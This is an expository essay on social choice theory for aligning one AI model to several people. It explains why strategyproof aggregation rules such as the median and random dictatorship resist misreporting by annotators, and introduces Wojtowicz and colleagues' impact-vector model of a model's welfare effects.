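# Strategyproof mechanisms for aligning one AI model to several people, and what random dictatorship guarantees

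## One model, several people, and the reason to misreport

A strategyproof mechanism is a rule for combining people's stated preferences under which nobody can get a better result by misreporting their own. Economists developed the idea for votes and auctions. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to, have since applied it to the question of how a single AI model should behave when the people it affects want different things. One such rule, random dictatorship, picks one person at random and does whatever that person likes best. A good deal of the theory leads back to this rule, even though it sounds like a bad way to decide anything.

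A developer usually trains one model for everybody, but people disagree about how it should behave. Some users want a chatbot to speak frankly about drugs, and others want it to refuse. People also disagree about how software that ranks patients for a scarce kidney should weigh years of life gained against years spent waiting. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem of social choice, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Even a developer who never considers how to combine preferences does so, because the usual training procedure combines them implicitly.

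### How developers collect preferences today

That procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) describe in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Human annotators pick which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. The developer uses many of these comparisons to fit a reward model, typically a second neural network, which gives each answer a numerical score that tends to be higher for answers people preferred. The developer then trains the original model, by trial and error, to produce answers with high scores. Developers have found annotators through work platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, so the people who give the feedback may not resemble the people the model will serve.

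A single comparison shows which answer someone prefers and nothing about how strongly. To recover strength, researchers assume that people choose with some noise. In the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a person who gets utility $u(A)$ from answer A and $u(B)$ from answer B picks A with probability

$$\sigma(u(A)-u(B)), \qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{e^a}{1+e^a}.$$

A gap of 0 gives A 50% of the time, a gap of 1 gives A 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 gives A 95% of the time.

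Standard RLHF fits one such utility function to everyone's comparisons, as if a single person had made them all. Suppose 60 annotators out of 100 firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B. The best-fitting utility gap between A and B is $\ln(60/40)$, about 0.41. One person who wavers and slightly favours A would produce the same gap. The disagreement is therefore lost before training starts, and training then pushes the model towards A. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite several recent studies that find flaws of this general kind in RLHF, including a tendency to give minority groups less weight.

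An obvious fix is to estimate each annotator's preferences separately and combine the estimates by an explicit rule. But then someone has to choose the rule, and annotators who know it can misreport their preferences to try to move the result in their favor.

### The terms

An *agent* is a person, or a group with shared preferences, whom the model should serve. The word never refers to the AI system. Agent $n$ has a utility function $u_n$, where $u_n(b)$ measures how good the model's behaviour $b$ is by that agent's true preferences. The agent's *report* $r_n$ is the set of preferences the agent states, true or not. A *mechanism* $M$ is a rule that maps the reports $(r_1,\dots,r_N)$ to a behaviour, or to a lottery over behaviours if the rule uses chance.

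A mechanism is *strategyproof* if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_n(M(u_n, r_{-n}))\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[u_n(M(r_n, r_{-n}))\big]$$

for every agent $n$, every true utility $u_n$, every false report $r_n$, and every list $r_{-n}$ of what the other agents report. The left side is what the agent can expect after telling the truth, the right side what the agent can expect after lying. This is a demanding condition. Truth has to be at least as good as any lie even when the others are lying, and even when the agent knows exactly what they have said. In return, an agent who faces a strategyproof mechanism doesn't have to guess what anyone else is up to.

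A mechanism is *unanimous* if, whenever all agents report the same preferences, it is certain to pick a behaviour that is best by those preferences. This condition is weak, but it rules out mechanisms that ignore all reports and always return the same behaviour. Such mechanisms are strategyproof, since no lie changes the outcome.

*Weighted utilitarian welfare* is the usual yardstick for how well a behaviour serves everybody together:

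$$W(b)=\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n\,u_n(b), \qquad w_n\ge 0,\quad \sum_n w_n=1.$$

Wojtowicz and colleagues base their choice of a weighted sum on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If society's preferences over uncertain prospects obey the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are, then a weighted sum of the members' utilities must represent society's preferences. The theorem does not determine the weights. The difficulty arises because $W$ depends on people's true utilities, while the developer has only their reports.

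### Three people and a scale of strictness

Ana, Ben and Chen share an assistant and have to choose how strict it is with risky requests, on a scale from 0 to 10. Ana wants 2, Ben wants 4 and Chen wants 9, and each is less happy the further the setting is from their own number.

If they take the average of the three reports, honest reports give 5. Ana can move the assistant closer to what she wants by reporting 0, which lowers the average to 4.33. Chen can respond by reporting 10, which raises it to 4.67. Ben wants exactly 4 and can get it by reporting 2. Nobody can then improve further, because Ana and Chen are at the ends of the scale and Ben has his ideal. All three reports are now false, and Ben had to know the other two to choose his.

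The median, the middle one of the three reports, is 4. If Ana reports 0, 1 or 3, it stays at 4, and she can move it only by reporting more than 4, which moves it away from what she wants. Similarly, Chen can't change the median with any report above 4, and a report below 4 moves it further from what Chen wants. Ben already has what he wants. The same reasoning works for any three numbers, so the median is strategyproof here, and it is also unanimous.

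Whether the median is also good for welfare depends on how fast people's utility falls with distance. If each person loses one unit per step, the losses add up to 7 at the median and 8 at the average, so the median is better. If losses grow with the square of the distance, they add up to 29 at the median and 26 at the average, so the average is better. Squaring gives more weight to Chen's distance of 5, which does not affect the median. A rule that took account of how strongly Chen feels would give Chen a reason to exaggerate.

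The median's resistance to lying depends on two conditions. The first is that preferences are *single-peaked*: each agent has one favourite point, and on either side of it, further away is worse. If Ana likes 2 best but dislikes half-measures so much that she prefers 9 to 4, she can gain by reporting 9, which moves the median to 9. The second condition is that all the options lie along one line. Moulin's *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980) studied rules of this kind, in which each agent reports only a favourite point, and found that the median has a central role among them when strategy is taken into account. But an AI model's behaviour rarely fits on one line. A chatbot can be strict about medicine and lax about politics, and its users may also care about length and tone.

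### Careless and unstable answers

Strategyproofness concerns only incentives. It assumes that agents have settled preferences, know them, and make the effort to state them. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* lists reasons why people's choices may differ from their preferences: habit, fatigue and other limits on thinking, the context of the question, and strategy. A strategyproof mechanism removes only the last of these.

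Laziness is a separate incentive problem. Under the median rule, Ana gains nothing by lying, but if her report seldom changes the result, she also gains little by thinking hard about it. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan therefore model an annotator's effort and truthfulness as two parts of a strategy in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*. They propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement that should reward both, but they describe its guarantees as results they hope to prove.

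Some people try hard and still give different answers on different days. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran two online studies, with 30 and 82 participants, in which people chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, with sixty choices in each. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, in a shuffled layout to make them harder to recognise. On the controversial pairs, participants departed from their own usual choice about 10 to 18% of the time on average. On the uncontroversial pairs in the second study, they did so 1% of the time or less. Accidental selections explain little of this, since the second study asked participants to confirm each choice and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. Participants also had no real outcome to influence.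 This instability should worry a designer because a rule for combining preferences matters most in the cases that divide people, and those were the cases in which the answers were less stable.

### Averaging preference vectors

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed much the same thing as averaging three numbers on a scale, but for real data, in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They used about 18.25 million pairwise comparisons from 1.3 million people, collected by the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. Their method learns a model of each voter from that voter's comparisons, merges the models into one, and uses the merged model to settle each new dilemma. In the version they built, a voter's model is a vector of weights on features such as the number and age of the victims. An outcome's score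 is the inner product of its features with those weights, and merging means averaging the vectors.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, asked what this averaging does to a minority. Their model has two groups, and everyone within a group has the same preference vector. The minority makes up a share $\alpha<0.5$ of the population. All vectors have length one, so people can misstate the direction of their preferences but cannot exaggerate their strength. The car chooses between pairs of outcomes whose differences are spread evenly over all directions. Each group wants the car to decide its way as often as possible.

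With this set-up the results follow from geometry. Two vectors at an angle $\varphi$ rank a random pair of outcomes differently with probability $\varphi/180°$. From this Feffer and colleagues derive the minority's share of the disputed cases under honest reports: the angle between the averaged vector and the majority's, divided by the angle between the minority's vector and the majority's. For a minority of 30% the formula gives these values:

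| Angle between the groups | Share of all cases in dispute | Disputes the 30% minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28.3% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 120° | 67% | 21.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |

The minority always wins less than 30%, and it does worst when it disagrees most. When the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions, the smaller one mostly shortens the larger one and hardly turns it. The car's decisions depend only on the direction of the averaged vector, so the shortening doesn't help the minority.

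These results assume honest reports. Suppose instead that each group can choose what to report, and that the majority's true vector is at 0° and the minority's is at 90°. If both report honestly, the average points to 23.2°. But if the majority reports a vector at −25.4°, away from the minority, the sideways parts of the two reports cancel and the average points to 0°, the majority's true direction. The minority can't improve this result by changing its own report, because with 30% of the weight it can turn the average at most 25.4° away from the majority's report (in general, $\arcsin\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$), and its honest report already does that. Its share of the disputes falls from 25.8% to zero.

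Feffer and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average equal its own true vector. So in any pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning a pair of definite reports where neither group gains by changing its own, the majority wins every dispute.

Such an equilibrium exists only when the angle between the groups is below $180°-\arcsin\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, which is about 155° for a 30% minority. Suppose the groups are 160° apart and the majority again reports −25.4°. The shorter way round from that report to the minority's true direction is now on the other side. The minority therefore shifts its report to that side, the majority has to move its own report back across, and the groups keep adjusting without settling. The limit falls to about 125° for a 45% minority and rises to about 174° for a 10% minority, so averaging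 is least stable when the two groups are close in size and nearly opposed.

The model is simplified, since real groups are not uniform and annotators answer comparisons instead of submitting vectors. Feffer and colleagues say the problems would remain if people within a group differed, but their proofs cover only the uniform case. They also argue, informally, that the members of a group need not collude, provided each knows the sizes of the groups and where the average points. That seems the weakest step, because one person among 1.3 million voters shifts the average by less than one part in a million, and few people seem likely to work out a clever lie for so small an effect. Strategic misreporting is more plausible in an organised campaign or a panel of a few dozen stakeholders.

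Feffer and colleagues consider replacing the average with the geometric median, the vector with the smallest total distance to all the reported ones, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues had shown in 2021 that it is not strategyproof in general. Another option is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle report for each feature separately. No individual can gain by misreporting under this rule, although a coordinated group sometimes can. With two uniform groups, however, the middle report on every feature is the majority's, so the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. The coordinate-wise median worked well for Ana, Ben and Chen, but it leaves this minority with less than honest averaging would. Feffer and colleagues also recommend deliberation alongside voting. Deliberation may change what people want, but it does not guarantee that they will report it honestly.

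Random dictatorship does better on both counts. A 30% minority has a 30% chance of supplying the vector, so on average it wins 30% of the disputes at every angle in the table. A false report has no effect unless its author is drawn, and then it can only hurt them. Feffer and colleagues still hesitate to recommend the method. They note that Allan Gibbard, who analysed such rules in the 1970s, found them unattractive because they leave too much to chance, and that Richard Zeckhauser doubted whether one person's preferences should settle momentous decisions for everyone. They suggest that the ethics of self-driving cars may be such a decision.

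## Random dictatorship and the theorems that single it out

To run a random dictatorship, a developer first fixes a non-negative weight $\lambda_n$ for every agent, with the weights adding up to one. After the agents report, a draw picks agent $n$ with probability $\lambda_n$, and the model behaves in whatever way is best according to that agent's report. With equal weights, each of $N$ agents has a $1/N$ chance of being picked. An ordinary dictatorship is the case where one agent has all the weight. The blog post *Lottery Voting* (2010) describes the electoral version, in which people vote as usual and one vote picked at random decides the outcome. The legal scholar Akhil Reed Amar discussed the idea in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1984.

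The proof that this rule is strategyproof is short. Let $b^*(r)$ be the behaviour that is best by report $r$. An agent who reports $r_n$ can expect utility

$$\lambda_n\,u_n\big(b^*(r_n)\big)+\sum_{m\neq n}\lambda_m\,u_n\big(b^*(r_m)\big).$$

The sum on the right does not contain $r_n$, so the agent can influence only the first term. An honest report makes that term as large as possible, because $b^*(r_n)$ is then what the agent likes best. No lie can therefore do better than the truth, whatever the others report. The rule is also unanimous, because if everyone likes the same outcome best, that outcome is chosen whomever the draw picks.

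In the earlier example, Ana, Ben and Chen want strictness levels of 2, 4 and 9. If they have equal weights and Ana reports 0, she swaps a one-third chance of 2 for a one-third chance of 0. Her report changes nothing when the draw picks Ben or Chen.

The proof treats the weights as constants, and it fails if they depend on the reports. Suppose the developer discards whichever report lies furthest from the average, as a precaution against outliers, and draws one of the other two with equal odds. If everyone reports honestly, the average is 5 and the developer discards Chen's report. The assistant then ends up at 2 or 4, on average 6 steps from Chen's ideal. But if Chen reports 5, the average falls to 3.67 and Ana's 2 becomes the outlier. The assistant then ends up at 4 or 5, on average 4.5 steps from Chen's ideal, so Chen does better by lying. Giving extra weight to people who report stronger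 feelings would also reward lying, since everyone could gain weight by exaggerating.

Weights can still differ for reasons unrelated to the reports. For example, a hospital could give patients more weight than managers. Wojtowicz and colleagues require the designer to set the weights before any reports arrive, and point out that honesty is then the best policy even for agents who don't know the weights.

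Under random dictatorship, only each agent's favourite affects the result. Bahel and Sprumont (2020), in *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, find the same feature in a wider family of rules. They see it as a strength because agents don't have to analyse their preferences in detail, and as a weakness because such rules ignore a lot of relevant information.

### What is possible without chance

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that, without chance, strategyproofness leaves very little room. Their theorem has four premises:

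- Agents rank the options, and the rule uses only these rankings, with no element of chance, to pick a single option.
- Agents may have any ranking of the options.
- At least three options can win under some combination of rankings.
- The rule is strategyproof.

It follows that one agent is a dictator, who always gets their favourite among the options that can win.

Suppose a chatbot can handle a question about drugs in three ways: answer frankly (F), answer with warnings (W), or refuse (R). Ana ranks them F, W, R. Ben ranks them W, R, F, and Chen ranks them R, W, F. The option with the most first places wins, and F wins any tie. If everyone is honest, each option has one first place and F wins, which is Chen's worst outcome. If Chen puts W first instead, W wins. The theorem implies that changing the rule to remove this incentive to lie will still leave someone an incentive to lie in another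 case, unless the change makes someone a dictator.

All four premises are necessary. If only two options can win, majority voting is strategyproof. If preferences are single-peaked along the line from F through W to R, so that nobody ranks W last, the median rule is strategyproof. If strategyproofness isn't required, the developer can use the rule above. If the developer allows chance, random dictatorship is possible.

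### Gibbard's theorem for rules that use chance

Ties are one reason to study voting rules that use chance. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, argues that a voting rule with ties is incomplete until it specifies how to break them. If it breaks them by lot, its outcome is a lottery.

In this version of the problem, each agent ranks a finite list of options without ties, and the rule turns the rankings into a probability for each option. But a ranking does not fully determine which lotteries an agent prefers. Ana might think W is nearly as good as F, or nearly as bad as R. Gibbard therefore calls a rule strategyproof only if no lie can raise an agent's expected utility on *any* utility scale that fits the agent's true ranking.

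A rule is *unilateral* if only one agent's ballot has any effect, and *duple* if only two fixed options can ever win. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule is a probability mixture of unilateral and duple rules, so it is equivalent to choosing one of these rules with fixed probabilities and then applying it.

Random dictatorship is a mixture of unilateral rules. Zeckhauser described a variation in which each voter gets several tickets for their first choice, fewer for their second, and so on, and one ticket drawn from the whole pile decides the outcome. This is also a mixture of unilateral rules, since each ticket reflects one person's ballot.

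Gibbard gives another example, built from duple rules, which draws two options from a hat and holds a majority vote between them. A person who submits a false ranking can only swing the vote towards the option they like less. With the rankings of Ana, Ben and Chen, W beats both F and R, and R beats F. So W, the compromise, wins with probability 2/3 and R with probability 1/3, while random dictatorship with equal weights gives each option 1/3. But if all three people ranked F first, the draw would still produce W and R a third of the time, and one of them would win.

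There are only two kinds of building block because strategyproofness limits how a change to a ballot can move probability. Suppose Ana's true ranking is F, W, R, and she likes F and W almost equally and R much less. If swapping F and W on her ballot raised their combined probability, she would gain by doing it. If the swap lowered their combined probability, someone with the same near-tie but the true ranking W, F, R would gain by making the opposite swap. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking can therefore move probability only between those two options. It also can't move probability away from the option that went up, or people would have a reason to rank their favourites lower.

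Gibbard then shows that the amount of probability that moves is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on Ana's own ballot and one that depends only on who prefers F to W. The parts that depend on a single ballot add up to the unilateral rules, and those that depend on a single comparison add up to the duple rules.

### Adding efficiency

A rule is *ex post efficient* if it never selects an option when there is another that every agent prefers. Gibbard shows that if there are at least three options, a strategyproof rule with this property must be a random dictatorship. He credits this result to Hugo Sonnenschein.

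The efficiency condition first eliminates duple rules. If a rule always picks W or R and everybody ranks F first, everybody prefers F to the winner, so an efficient mixture can't include that rule. The same argument works for any pair as long as there is a third option.

Suppose a unilateral rule counts only Ana's ballot and gives W some chance even though she prefers F to W. The other ballots have no effect, so W would have the same chance if everyone else also preferred F to W, which would violate efficiency. The rule must therefore give no chance to W or any other option except Ana's favourite. Each rule left in the mixture is a dictatorship, so the mixture is a random dictatorship.

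Dutta, Peters and Sen (2007) note in *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes* that unanimity, a weaker condition, is enough. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) points out that if the rule must also treat all agents equally, the weights have to be equal.

Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, proved that a unanimous rule that leaves little enough to chance is either dictatorial or open to manipulation. A designer therefore can't avoid both problems by keeping only a little chance, perhaps for close calls.

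Ties within a ranking complicate the theorem. Gibbard's counterexample is a dictator with a "prime henchman", who chooses among the dictator's favourites whenever there are several. Neither can gain by lying, but the rule is not a mixture of unilateral and duple rules, because the henchman's ballot sometimes affects the outcome. Gibbard did not think this offered much hope, since any strategyproof rule must still behave like such a mixture whenever nobody is indifferent. Random dictatorship also loses some of its properties when rankings can contain ties, which is the problem the title of the 2015 paper refers to. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that no agent is exactly indifferent about any choice the model will face.

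### When agents can report how strongly they feel

Rankings leave out how strongly people hold their preferences, so a developer might do better by asking for more information. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended the analysis to procedures in which people choose from any finite set of strategies, such as ratings on a scale.

One rule for two people tries to use such ratings. Ana and Ben each rate three options, giving their favourite 1, their least favourite 0, and the other a number in between. If their favourites differ and both rate the third option above 0.5, the rule picks that option. Otherwise it flips a coin between their favourites. Suppose Ana likes F best, Ben likes R best, and each rates W at 0.6 and the other's favourite at 0. The rule picks W, so both get 0.6 instead of an expected 0.5 from the coin flip.

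But suppose Ana's real favourite is W, with F second and R last. If she is honest, the favourites are W and R. Ben rates F at 0, so the rule flips a coin and she can expect 0.5. If she instead claims that her favourite is F, which is more extreme, and rates W at 0.6, then W looks like the compromise. The rule picks W for certain and she gets 1.

Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 that such problems are unavoidable. In Dutta and colleagues' version of his theorem, there are finitely many options, at least three, and agents judge lotteries by expected utility. An agent may have any utility function with a single favourite option, including one with ties among the other options. Even though agents report their whole utility functions, a rule is strategyproof and unanimous if and only if it is a random dictatorship.

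Hylland never published his paper proving this result, and Dutta and colleagues gave a simpler proof in 2007. John Hegeman of Stanford then noticed that one step of the simpler proof swapped the order of two limits without justification. In an erratum, Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) repaired half of the step, but the other half needed an extra assumption, for instance that an option everybody likes least never wins. They could not show that the extra assumption was unnecessary. The full theorem therefore depends on Hylland's proof and on independent work by Nandeibam, who had a proof by 2004 and published on the subject in 2013. Bahel and Sprumont treat the result as established, but they stress that it requires every ranking of the options to be possible.

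The 2007 paper gives an example in which utilities can't differ by less than some fixed amount, and a rule other than random dictatorship is also strategyproof and unanimous. Dutta and colleagues argue that as this minimum difference shrinks towards zero, any convergent sequence of such rules must approach a random dictatorship. A questionnaire with a few coarse grades may therefore allow other rules, but this possibility disappears as the grades become finer.

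In 2002 Dutta, Peters and Sen extended the result from finite lists to convex sets with two or more dimensions, which matters here because an AI model's behaviour varies along continuous dimensions. A set is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. The theorem assumes that preferences are continuous, have a single peak, and are strictly convex, which means that a blend of two equally good points is better than either. Under these assumptions, random dictatorships are again the only strategyproof and unanimous rules.

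The 2002 theorem holds only in more than one dimension, because the median is strategyproof on a line. It also depends on which preferences are allowed. The coordinate-wise median is strategyproof if people judge each feature separately. But someone who wants a chatbot to be strict about medicine only if it is also strict about law may gain by misreporting one of the two, and the theorem allows such preferences.

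Linear preferences are not strictly convex, because when an agent's utility is a weighted sum of features, a blend of two equally good behaviours is exactly as good as either. Wojtowicz and colleagues emphasise that the classical theorems need a richer set of preferences than this, and that other strategyproof rules exist when preferences are linear.

### Efficient after the draw, but not before it

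Ex post efficiency concerns the outcome after the draw. If Ana is drawn and the model does what she likes best, no other option would be preferred by everyone, because Ana wouldn't prefer it. Before the draw, however, everyone may prefer a different arrangement to random dictatorship.

Bahel and Sprumont illustrate this with a city council that has to choose a site for an airport. Ann values site *a* at 1, *b* at 0.99 and *c* at 0. Bob values *c* at 1, *b* at 0.99 and *a* at 0. Flipping a fair coin to choose between their favourites gives each of them an expected value of 0.5, although site *b* would give both of them 0.99. A strategyproof and unanimous rule can't choose *b*. Bahel and Sprumont show that a rule that chose *b* here would also have to choose it when both of them consider it barely better than their worst site, and one of them could then gain by lying.

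*Ex ante efficiency* is the stronger property that no other lottery is better for everyone before the draw. Gibbard proved that only a plain dictatorship is both strategyproof and ex ante efficient when there are at least three options. Suppose Ana has a weight of 0.3 and wants F, everyone else wants R, and each side values its own favourite at 1 and the other's at 0. The lottery is worth 0.3 to Ana and 0.7 to the others. If W is worth 0.8 to everybody, they would all prefer W for certain. Changing the weights doesn't prevent this unless one person gets all the weight, because everyone would still prefer W if its value were high enough.

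Dutta and colleagues give a more extreme case with 1,000 voters and 1,001 options. Every voter has a different favourite, and all of them rank the same option second. Random dictatorship never picks that shared second choice. With equal weights, each voter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting their favourite and otherwise gets something they like less than the second choice. I think this is the most serious objection to the rule, because it doesn't depend on how people feel about lotteries. A later section shows how much welfare can be lost in such cases.

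### Objections to deciding by lot

Random dictatorship can also go against a large majority. If 60% of people want F and 40% want R, it picks R 40% of the time with equal weights. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (Mennle and Seuken, 2015) compares random dictatorship with plurality voting, where the option with the most first places wins. If the aim is to pick the most popular favourite, plurality always succeeds when people are honest, but people can manipulate it. Random dictatorship is strategyproof but sometimes picks a different option.

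Whether that is a mistake depends on what the developer owes the 40%. If the same split recurs on every question, they never get the answer they prefer under plurality. Gibbard himself called mixtures of unilateral and duple rules "grossly defective" as a way for a community to decide, and he took his theorem to show how much a community gives up by requiring strategyproofness. A defender of random dictatorship can accept the theorem but argue that the alternatives work well only if people don't exploit them.

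People may also distrust the draw itself. Walsh (2023), in *Mechanisms that Play a Game, not Toss a Coin*, imagines a chair telling a voter that their candidate lost because the draw picked somebody else. The voter has little choice but to trust the chair. A single draw gives almost no evidence of whether it was fair, and an auditor may need to observe a great many draws to be confident. True randomness is also hard to obtain.

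Walsh had met this concern in practice. In 2012, German prosecutors investigated transplant centres where doctors had lied about how ill their patients were to move them up the waiting list, and donations fell by around 30% the next year. When Walsh later helped to update a multinational system for matching organs to patients, the brief ruled out chance so that others could audit the system. This response to the scandal excluded random dictatorship, even though random dictatorship is meant to solve the problem of misreporting.

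Walsh proposes replacing the draw with a game. Each of $n$ agents submits a favourite and a whole number from 0 to $n-1$. The chair adds up the numbers, divides by $n$ and keeps the remainder $j$, and agent $j+1$ becomes the dictator. Anyone can check this arithmetic afterwards. If Ana, Ben and Chen submit 2, 2 and 0, the sum is 4, the remainder after division by 3 is 1, and the second agent, Ben, decides.

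If even one agent picks a number uniformly at random and independently of the others, every remainder is equally likely, whatever the others do. If two or more agents do so, nobody can gain by changing their own number, so this is an equilibrium. Walsh cites experiments in which people competing at rock-paper-scissors produced sequences as random as a computer's.

Walsh's version is not strategyproof. If Chen finds out that the other two have submitted 2 and 2, Chen can submit 1, which makes the remainder 2 and Chen the dictator. An honest report of one's favourite is still best, so the manipulation affects only the numbers. But Walsh's version relies on keeping the numbers secret until all of them are in, whereas the original rule is strategyproof even if everybody knows everyone else's report. A voter who didn't trust the chair to draw fairly now has to trust the chair not to leak the numbers,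 unless the voters can somehow seal them.

Bahel and Sprumont consider another replacement for the coin, an uncertain event such as a horse race. Ann decides if horse 1 wins and Bob decides if horse 2 wins, but they swap horses if each reports that the other's horse is more likely to win. Neither can gain by lying about the race or the airport, and if they disagree about which horse is more likely to win, each believes that they are more likely to decide. They could not both believe this with a coin whose odds everybody knows. The winning site is still always somebody's favourite, so the race does not help the compromise get chosen.

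Zeckhauser's doubt about letting one person settle a momentous decision applies most clearly to a single draw. A chatbot makes many small decisions, and the developer could draw a new agent for each one. Over 1,000 questions, a group with 30% of the weight would then decide about 300, and 95% of the time the number would lie between 272 and 328. With a single draw at the start, the group would decide either all of them or none. In the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, the two procedures have the same expected effect on every agent, and a single trained model can reproduce that effect without any draw of agents. The drawback of a separate draw for each question is that two users who ask the same thing about drugs may get different responses, one a frank answer and the other a refusal.

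## Impact: a model's effect on each person as one vector

To compare one draw at the start with a new draw for every question, a developer has to add up how a model's many small decisions affect each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues do this with a single vector called the model's *impact*. Anyone who knows a person's preferences can work out that person's welfare from the impact, without knowing the individual decisions or the model's parameters.

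### From one decision to the impact vector

In this set-up, an AI system faces *queries*, and each query $z$ is a choice between two options, such as two patients for one kidney or two answers to one prompt. A feature map $\phi$ describes each option by a list of $k$ numbers. Agent $n$ has a preference vector $\theta_n$ with one weight per feature, and the agent's utility from an option is the inner product of that vector with the option's features. An agent's preference between the two options therefore depends only on the difference in their features. If $\alpha_z$ is the first option's features minus the second's, agent $n$'s utility from the first option is higher by $\alpha_z\cdot\theta_n$.

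Suppose the features are years of life gained and years spent waiting. The first patient would gain 12 years and has waited 2, and the second would gain 7 and has waited 6, so $\alpha_z=(5,-4)$. An agent with weights $(0.2,\,0.1)$ prefers the first patient by $1.0-0.4=0.6$. An agent with weights $(0.1,\,0.3)$ gets $0.5-1.2=-0.7$, so prefers the second.

The system has its own parameter vector $\theta$, also with one entry per feature. It picks the first option with probability $\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta)$, the logistic formula that describes noisy human choices. With $\theta=(0.2,\,0.1)$ it picks the first patient about 65% of the time.

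If the system picks the first option with probability $p$, agent $n$ can expect $p$ times the utility of the first option plus $1-p$ times the utility of the second. A coin flip would give the plain average of the two utilities. The difference between these amounts is $(p-\tfrac12)(\alpha_z\cdot\theta_n)$. The agent's welfare is the average of this difference over the queries the system will meet in use:

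$$U_n(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[(\alpha_z\cdot\theta_n)\big(\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta)-\tfrac12\big)\Big].$$

Since $\theta_n$ is the same in every query, it can move outside the average, which leaves

$$U_n(\theta)=\theta_n\cdot\psi(\theta),\qquad \psi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta)-\tfrac12\big)\Big].$$

The vector $\psi(\theta)$ is the impact. Wojtowicz and colleagues compare it to a list of quantities delivered, where $\theta_n$ lists the value agent $n$ puts on one unit of each. If the kidney decision above were the only query, the impact would be about $(0.73,\,-0.58)$. On average, the system's choice would give 0.73 more years of life than a coin flip, and the recipient would have waited 0.58 years less. The first agent's welfare would be 0.09 and the second's −0.10.

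An agent with negative welfare would be better off if the system flipped coins. This baseline affects percentage comparisons, such as a claim that one mechanism attains 80% of the welfare of another, but not which of two models an agent prefers. The average also depends on the mix of queries, which Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge a developer may not know, even approximately.

### Two queries and three agents

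A small example is enough to follow most of the theory, and later sections return to it. A chatbot gets questions about drugs and questions about politics, equally often, and gives either a frank or a guarded answer. The first feature is 1 for a frank answer about drugs and the second is 1 for a frank answer about politics. Otherwise they are 0. The two queries are therefore $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the impact is

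$$\psi(\theta)=\Big(\tfrac12\big(\sigma(\theta_1)-\tfrac12\big),\ \tfrac12\big(\sigma(\theta_2)-\tfrac12\big)\Big).$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two entries of the chatbot's parameter. Each coordinate of the impact lies between −¼ (always guarded) and ¼ (always frank), so the possible impacts fill a square.

Three agents with equal weight use the chatbot. Agent A has preference vector $(3,3)$ and wants frank answers on both subjects. B has $(-1,3)$ and wants frank answers only about politics. C has $(-1,-3)$ and wants guarded answers on both, but cares three times as much about politics as about drugs. Each agent's *ideal impact*, the feasible impact the agent likes best, is a corner of the square: $(¼,¼)$ for A, $(-¼,¼)$ for B and $(-¼,-¼)$ for C. An ideal impact need not point in the same direction as the preference vector. For example, B cares more about politics than about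 drugs, but the two components of B's ideal impact are equal in size.

### Which impacts a model can have

The first theorem of Wojtowicz and colleagues describes the set of possible impacts in general. Each query contributes $\alpha_z$ times a number between −½ and ½, weighted by how often the query comes up, so its possible contributions form a line segment centred on zero. Adding one point from each segment gives a possible impact, and all such sums form a convex polytope called a *zonotope*. It is symmetric about zero because giving the opposite answer to every query reverses the impact. Two queries with non-parallel vectors give a parallelogram, such as the square above, and three in a plane, no two parallel, give a hexagon.

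It isn't obvious that a model can reach the whole zonotope, because a model with few parameters can't set its answer to each query separately. Suppose the chatbot also gets questions about drug policy, where frankness counts on both features, so that the third query is $(1,1)$ and all three are equally common. The parameter has only two entries, so the first two choice probabilities determine the third. A chatbot that is frank 75% of the time on each of the first two subjects must be frank 90% of the time on the third, so it can't combine 75%, 75% and 50%. But a chatbot that is frank about 58.5%, 58.5% and 66.5% of the time has exactly the same impact as that unreachable combination would, and therefore gives each agent the same welfare as the combination would.

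By the theorem, this always works. Every impact in the interior of the zonotope comes from some parameter, and from only one if the parameter lies in the span of the queries. (Any part of $\theta$ at right angles to all the queries has no effect on any choice, so it can be left out.) The proof uses the function

$$\Phi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\log\big(1+e^{\alpha_z\cdot\theta}\big)-\tfrac12\,\alpha_z\cdot\theta\Big],$$

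whose gradient is the impact $\psi(\theta)$. This function has the shape of a bowl. Within the span of the queries it is strictly convex, which means that no two points have the same gradient, so no two parameters there have the same impact.

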